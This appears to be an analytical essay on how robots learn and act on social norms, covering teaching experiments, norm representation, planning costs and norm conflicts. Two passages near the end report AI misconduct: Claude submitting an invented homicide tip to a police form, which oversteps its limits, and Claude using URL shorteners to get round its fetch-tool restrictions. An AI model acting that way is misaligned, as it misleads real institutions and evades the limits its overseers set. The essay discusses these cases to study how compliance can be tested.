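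Let π(a | s; w) be the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, where w stands for its current reward estimates. After an instruction, the agent adjusts w to make the recommended action more probable. After a score f, it adjusts w to reduce this quantity:

−f × log π(a | s; w)

A positive score makes the action more probable, and a negative score makes it less probable. The agent can therefore use both kinds of teaching to improve the same set of estimates.

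The teachers in this experiment were also programs. Some scored each action by its long-term consequences, given how the agent was currently behaving. This worked badly. Agents that gave weight to future rewards reached the goal but committed many violations, while agents that gave weight mainly to immediate rewards committed few violations but hardly ever reached the goal. Scoring only the latest step, with an immediate penalty for a violation, worked better for agents that gave weight to future rewards. When teachers mixed this kind of evaluation with instruction, more instruction tended to reduce violations and more evaluation tended to help agents reach the goal. A mixture of 70 per cent instruction and 30 per cent evaluation seemed the best compromise, although the proportions made only a modest difference.

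In *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), Rosen, Hsiung and colleagues let teachers comment on whole rooms as well as single steps. A teacher could say which rooms were acceptable to enter instead of correcting the robot's path through each one. The robot learned faster and performed better.

Both studies represent norms as a reward function, the kind of representation that Malle and colleagues criticised in 2019. A low value for red cells keeps the agent out of them, but does not indicate whether people forbid entry or whether the cells are merely unpleasant to cross. The agent also has no estimate of how many people follow the norm. The experiments support mixed teaching, at least in a small simulated world, but they do not show that a robot taught this way has norms in Malle's sense.

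### How people teach and when they trust the robot

Vivienne Chi, a researcher at Brown, and Malle studied how people teach artificial agents. Hsiung and colleagues, summarising the pair's first experiments, report that most people who trained an agent for a medical setting chose to combine instruction with evaluation. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), participants taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in healthcare. Each time the robot proposed an action, they could either tell it what to do or evaluate its proposal, and 89.5 per cent of them used both methods.

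People also chose their teaching methods systematically, according to the difficulty of the task, the robot's latest action and its progress so far. The conference poster *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (Chi and Malle, 2023) adds people's growing or shrinking trust in the robot to the list. A robot may therefore be able to infer from a teacher's choice of method how well the teacher thinks it is doing. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) warns that algorithms may lose valuable information if they accept only one type of feedback or treat variation in it as noise. Hsiung and colleagues used simulated teachers that switched between methods at random, so their agent had no such pattern to learn from. They suggest that human teachers might do better for this reason.

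Teaching also affects how much people trust the robot. Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, randomly assigned people either to teach a virtual robot interactively or to supervise it. Over 15 trials, the robot went from making frequent mistakes to performing almost flawlessly. The teachers lost less trust at the start than the supervisors did and became more confident that the robot would do well on additional tasks. They also took more credit for its improvement, even when it learned slowly.

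The researchers controlled the robot's performance in this experiment, so the teachers' belief that they had improved it is not evidence that they did. This matters for the norm-learning game because people who taught the robot also help decide whether it is ready for work, and they may trust it partly because they taught it. It would be safer to have community members who took no part in the training judge the result.

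Performance still seems to matter more than the teaching method. According to the title of a 2025 paper by Chi and Malle, listed by Brown University, teaching methods shape what people expect, but performance determines their trust in robot learners. If this holds in real workplaces, helping to teach a robot may sustain people's trust through its early mistakes but will not make up for continued failure.

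### Learning norms from text

In 2019, Malle and colleagues considered verbal instruction difficult for machines because an instruction never fully specifies the context or the action. Olson and Forbus (2021), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, took up their proposal and built a system that learns norms from English sentences. It turns each sentence into a record with fields for the behaviour, the context, how permissible the behaviour is and how common it is. For example, "You should not eat on the bus" gives information about permissibility, while "People never eat on the bus" gives information about prevalence.

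Either of these last two places can remain empty, so the system can store half of the evidence for a norm and add the rest later. It can also record that cheating is both forbidden and common. Under Malle's definition, a ban on cheating would stop being a norm if too few people obeyed it, but a robot would still need to know about the ban.

Olson and Forbus use a rule to combine statements from different people, and the result does not depend on the order of the statements, unlike with the weighted average that Sarathy and colleagues used for uncertainty intervals. However, their system classifies behaviour only as obligatory, optional or impermissible, so it cannot distinguish "suggested" from "required". It also learns from explicit statements of norms, which people rarely make in ordinary life.

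Language models learn from much more varied text, acquiring most of their knowledge by predicting the next word in enormous collections of writing. They can state a norm, list exceptions to it and explain how it conflicts with another. The 2019 paper does not discuss them. Brown University's list of Malle's publications includes a 2024 review by Malle and Chi, *Norm Learning, Teaching, and Change*, but no title about norm learning by language models. Applying the 2019 objections to these models is therefore an inference from Malle's arguments, not his stated view.

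Several of the objections no longer hold. A language model can put what it has learned into words. It can learn about prohibitions without breaking them, because people write down rules, complaints and stories about offenders. They also describe the different duties of teachers and students, so a model need not infer that a teacher who walks around the classroom is misbehaving.

Prevalence remains a problem because people write about the customer who jumped the queue and not about the hundreds who waited. Text is therefore probably better evidence of what people demand than of how often they do it. A model's training text also comes from many communities, so researchers would have to check the model's answers against those of the staff on a particular ward, just as they would with the answers of online participants.

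Being able to state a norm does not show that the norm guides behaviour. A model might correctly say that one should be quiet in a patient's room and then direct a robot to enter while talking. Even if the robot stayed silent, the "facsimile problem" that Haas and colleagues describe would remain. Developers also commonly train language models further with reinforcement learning, partly on people's ratings of their answers. A good rating can mean that an answer respected a norm or just that the rater liked it, so Malle's worry about confusing norms with desires applies here too.

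Language models could nevertheless make the hybrid approach easier. A model could draft candidate norms for a hospital ward, including prohibitions that few people would think to name. The staff could then accept or reject each one and say how strongly they demand it. In the norm-learning game, a model could interpret corrections in a teacher's own words, so designers would not need to limit teachers to a few fixed types of correction. To estimate prevalence, the robot or its designers would still have to observe what the staff do.

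## Acting on norms and judging the result

Before a robot can act on its norms, it has to work out which of them apply in its current context. Malle and colleagues list the parts of a context as the place, the time, the kind of event, who is present in what role, and the agent's own role. They describe two ways these parts could activate norms and leave open which one people use.

### Recognising the context

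In one model, the agent collects features until one context is clearly more likely than the others, then activates all the norms stored for that context. A bed, a drip stand and a person in a gown would together activate the norms for a patient's room. In the other model, each feature activates its own norms directly, without the agent first identifying the context. Someone else's phone activates the norms for other people's phones, and a person giving a speech activates the norms for speeches. This second model works as long as features that belong together usually occur together.

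The two models fail differently. If a robot that identifies whole contexts mistakes a patient's room for the nurses' break room, it gets most of its norms wrong. A robot that relies on single features makes smaller mistakes, but it misses norms that depend on a combination of features. For example, it should keep quiet if a person is lying still with closed eyes in a hospital bed, but get help if the person is on a corridor floor. Storing every combination as a separate context is impractical, since ten yes-or-no features already give 1,024 combinations.

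Malle and colleagues suggest a way to combine the models. A few conspicuous objects activate some norms, and the robot uses these norms to guess the context, then looks for further features that would confirm the guess. The method assumes that norms are highly specific to their contexts. People accepted about half of the prescriptions taken from other scenes, so an activated norm probably narrows down the context less than Malle and colleagues expect.

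In 2019 Malle and his co-authors considered the scene understanding this required "out of reach". Programs could classify objects, but could not recognise the relations that define a context, such as a person in a certain role performing a certain action in a certain space. Some of these relations become visible only over time, and testing every possible one would take too long. They therefore advised limiting a robot to one domain, such as a nursing home, and giving it a list of telltale signs to look for.

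This assessment is out of date. The general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026 accept photographs and often video along with text, and can describe who is doing what. From a picture of a hospital ward, they can typically report that a nurse is adjusting a drip while a visitor sits by the bed, without special training on hospitals. But a camera still can't show some relevant facts, such as whether the visitor is the patient's legal guardian or whether the patient asked an hour ago not to be disturbed. To learn such facts, a robot needs records, a memory and the ability to ask.

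### From norms to plans

Once the robot has activated the right norms, they have to affect its plans. In the 2019 proposal, prescriptions create goals, and the normative demand of each prescription sets the goal's priority. Permissions confirm goals that the robot already has. Prohibitions stop it from pursuing a goal if any action or consequence along the way is forbidden.

Ideally, the robot would check every possible plan against every norm, but Malle and colleagues warn that this quickly becomes unmanageable. Suppose a robot has 20 actions to choose from at each step and knows 200 norms. There are 3.2 million possible plans of five steps, and checking every step of each plan against every norm takes 3.2 billion comparisons. Plans of ten steps would take about 20 quadrillion comparisons.

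They suggest that the robot rely mainly on the prescriptions for its current context, because these are few and, if they are the right ones, safe to pursue. When a goal matches none of them, the robot can ask a person whether to go ahead. This checks the robot's goals but not how it pursues them. For example, a robot whose duties include delivering medicine could reveal a patient's illness by reading the label aloud in the corridor. A designer would still need to give the robot a short list of serious prohibitions to check at every step.

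Malle and colleagues gave a more formal account in 2020, starting from the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. It consists of:

- a set of states that the world can be in
- a set of actions
- the probability Pr(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward Rₐ(s, s′) for that change

The solution is a policy, a rule that selects an action in each state to maximize the total reward. For a delivery robot, one state might be "outside room 12 with the medicine", and the designer might reward the robot for reaching "medicine delivered" quickly.

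The 2020 paper calls a robot of this kind "the ultimate rationally selfish agent", because its actions have value only through the states they bring about. The robot has no reason to deliver information politely if being blunt has the same result. It also decides based on the current state alone, whereas norms reflect what other people have done. Including everyone's past actions in the state would make the calculation intractable.

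Both difficulties seem smaller than the paper suggests. The reward in the formula depends on the action as well as the states, so a designer can penalise bluntness directly. A stored estimate of prevalence can also summarise what people have done, so the agent doesn't need a full history. Finding a common measure for speed and politeness is harder. Engineers can measure efficiency in seconds or kilowatt-hours, but courtesy has no such unit, and its value may change unexpectedly.

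Malle and colleagues express efficiency in units of normative demand instead of expressing courtesy in units of reward. "Be efficient" becomes one more norm, with a demand of 0.3 in their example, and members of the community teach the robot how it compares with the others. The robot looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty for violations. This lets the people who work with the robot decide how much its speed matters. But with a fixed penalty of 0.3, a ten-second delay counts the same as a two-hour one. An algorithm by Kasenberg and Scheutz, described in the 2019 paper, addresses this by making the penalty grow with the duration of a violation as well as the strength of the norm.

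In this scheme, a robot is penalized for violating norms but not rewarded for complying with them. At any moment a robot is refraining from countless forbidden acts, such as crashing into each object in the room, and rewards for refraining would add up without limit. Rewards for following prescriptions could also backfire, since a robot rewarded for announcing itself might do so all day. But with only penalties, a robot has reason to act only when a prescription demands it, so its designer must enter every task as a prescription.

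*What Properties of Norms can we Implement in Robots?* uses behaviour trees, which organise the choice differently. The robot repeatedly runs through the tree from the top, and each branch returns "succeeded", "failed" or "not yet finished". A "sequence" carries out its steps in order and stops if one fails, while a "fallback" tries alternatives until one works. To deliver medicine, a sequence could have the robot check that it is at the right door, announce the delivery, take the medicine inside and hand it over.

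This structure suits some properties of norms better than others. A condition at the start of a branch can limit a norm to its context, and a prohibition can make a branch fail. The tree also fixes the order of actions, which a demand value cannot do. Graded demand is harder to represent because an ordinary tree tries its alternatives in a set order instead of scoring and comparing them. The tree also has no obvious place for prevalence. A designer could add a step that scores the alternatives and reorders the branches, but that step, rather than the tree, would then resolve the conflicts.

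### When norms conflict

Suppose a robot brings medicine to a patient who is asleep. It can enter without speaking, announce itself first or wait until the patient wakes. Each option breaks at least one norm. An option's penalty is the sum of the demand values of the norms it breaks. The values here are invented for illustration, except the 0.3 for efficiency, which comes from the paper.

| Option | Norms broken | Cost if "be quiet" is 0.5 | Cost if "be quiet" is 0.8 |
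|---|---|---|---|
| **Enter unannounced** | Announce yourself (0.7) | **0.7** | **0.7** |
| **Announce itself** | Be quiet (0.5 or 0.8) | **0.5** | **0.8** |
| **Wait** | Be efficient (0.3), be punctual (0.8) | **1.1** | **1.1** |

When the demand to be quiet has a strength of 0.5, the robot's best option is to announce itself. If the ward raises that strength to 0.8, perhaps at night, the robot should enter silently.

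It is doubtful whether demands can be added like this, because the distances between them are uncertain. Both choices in the table depend only on the order of the demands, so uneven distances would not change them. But if "be quiet" is at 0.8 and punctuality falls to 0.6 because the medicine is less urgent, the violated demands add up to 0.9 for waiting and 0.7 for entering silently, so the robot still enters. If a mild prescription such as efficiency should really be at 0.05 instead of 0.3, the total for waiting would be only 0.65, and the robot should wait.

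Adding up violations also makes the result depend on how the designer divides up the norms. Efficiency and punctuality both count against waiting, although they may be largely the same objection to delay. Enough mild violations can also outweigh a serious one. Four at 0.3 come to 1.2, which is more than breaking the strongest possible prohibition. A robot could instead avoid the option with the single worst violation, but it would then ignore how many lesser norms it broke.

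Malle and colleagues have the robot seek human help in such cases, but define the rule loosely. They mention a hard threshold, "such as D_f < 0.5", below which the robot must consult a supervisor before it trades norms off. Taken literally, this means the robot asks about mild norms like efficiency but trades off strong prescriptions without asking. On a scale where prohibitions are negative, it would also ask about every prohibition, however mild. It would be more useful for the robot to consult someone when even its best option breaks a strong norm, or when its two best options are nearly equal. Both conditions hold in the last column of the table. A designer would still have to decide what the robot does while it waits for an answer.

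### The letter and the spirit of a norm

A nurse would probably solve the medicine problem by thinking about what the norms are for. People announce themselves so that they don't startle a patient or catch them undressed, and an announcement does little good if it wakes the patient. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that rigid interpretation often misses this "spirit". They think purely data-driven methods such as reinforcement learning can't adequately capture it during live interaction, and that robots need to combine such methods with common-sense inference.

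Matthias Scheutz co-wrote both this objection and the 2019 paper. The objection applies to Malle's five-part format, which does not include a norm's purpose. Malle and colleagues could reply that a room with a sleeping patient is a variant of the context with its own norms. This handles exceptions that somebody has foreseen or corrected. A robot that also stored a norm's purpose could handle some that nobody has foreseen or corrected, for instance by inferring that a flashing light would disturb the patient as much as a voice.

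A robot that reasons from purposes will sometimes break a norm deliberately, and people will want to know whether it was right to do so. *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* offers guidelines for such cases, based on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of how people justify claims to one another.

A recent incident shows the danger of following only the letter of instructions. Anthropic had given its model Claude Haiku 4.5 the task of making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model sent an invented tip through a police form. Its instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal details or sending anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's account as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police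 a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. One could argue that a false lead is destructive and was therefore already forbidden, but an agent has to ask what the list was meant to prevent to see this.

### Norms that a robot should not follow

A robot can also do harm by following a norm exactly as people intend it. Critics of norm-compliant robots imagine a receptionist robot in western Europe that politely asks visitors to uncover their faces because most people there expect it. This request disrespects Muslim women who veil. Putting the robot's norms to a vote would not solve the problem, since a majority can impose its norms on everyone else.

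Asking people what they expect can mislead even when nobody is prejudiced. Sometimes most members of a group privately dislike a norm but follow it because each believes the others support it, which social scientists call pluralistic ignorance. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found it among students, many of whom disliked heavy drinking on campus and thought they were unusual. A survey of such a group could record strong support for a norm that few members want. A robot that followed the norm would make it look even more popular, so designers should at least exclude robots when estimating how many follow a norm.

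Malle and colleagues rely on the community to correct such faults. They also expect the norm-learning game to help by exposing inconsistencies in what people teach. This should work when teachers disagree, or when one teacher demands prompt help for some patients but not others. It will not reveal a prejudice that all the teachers apply consistently. Pluralistic ignorance is also hard to detect this way, because it makes people's answers agree. The teachers may also not include the people a norm harms, for example if a hospital recruits only staff.

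Community correction is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Designers could improve it by including patients and visitors, and by asking each person in private what they want others to do and what they think others want. A gap between the two answers would suggest pluralistic ignorance.

Some protection also has to come from outside the community's current opinions. Taylor Olson, a researcher at Northwestern University, argues that systems that learn norms only from evidence behave ethically only if they are lucky in what people teach them. He proposes giving them moral "guard rails" and testing how much they depend on this luck. An assessor could test this dependence by having teachers insist on a discriminatory rule and checking whether the robot adopts it.

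Malle's hybrid approach allows for guard rails, because its starting norm base can include legal and moral norms. But the papers do not specify which of these norms teachers should be unable to change. Whoever chooses them will face the critics' other objection, that it is paternalistic to decide for people which norms are good for them. Laws against discrimination are a reasonable place to start, because their authority does not depend on the designer's opinion.

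### Telling competence from conformity

Even with good norms, a robot may behave correctly only because it has had no reason or opportunity to do otherwise. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its webpage-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that these and the other incidents it reported had minimal real-world impact.

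Malle distinguishes complying with a norm from behaving in line with it. He had robots in mind, so applying the distinction to this case is an interpretation. As long as Claude fetched only the pages the tool allowed, its behaviour did not show that it was complying with a restriction, because the tool would have kept it within the limits anyway. The workaround has several possible explanations. Claude may have treated the limit as a technical fault rather than something people demanded. It may have recognised the demand but given more weight to finishing the task, or wrongly concluded that the restriction did not apply there. Each explanation calls for a different correction, and the behaviour alone does not show which one is right.

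To find out, an assessor has to change the situation. One test is to remove a barrier but leave the rule in force. An agent that followed the rule only because of the barrier will now break it. The opposite test is to place the agent where the usual norm does not hold. A robot that has learned to be silent near hospital beds should raise the alarm in a fire, and should speak up on a ward where the staff have told it that patients want to hear who is coming in.

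The assessor should also ask for reasons. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* argues that an agent with explicit norms can point to them when it justifies an action, even in a conflict. Language models complicate this test because they can produce a convincing reason that had no influence on what they did. The assessor can check whether a reason mattered by changing the facts it depends on. If the medicine robot says it entered silently because the ward strongly demands quiet, the assessor can lower that demand from 0.8 to 0.5. By the costs in the table, the robot should now announce itself. If it still enters silently, the reason it gave probably did not influence its action.

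The assessor can also test how the robot handles conflicts between norms by asking it, before it acts, which norms each option would violate and which matters most. Afterwards, a competent robot should acknowledge the norm it broke, perhaps by apologising to a patient it woke. The assessor should include some situations without conflict, because a model trained on many discussions of moral dilemmas may report a conflict whenever it is asked about one.
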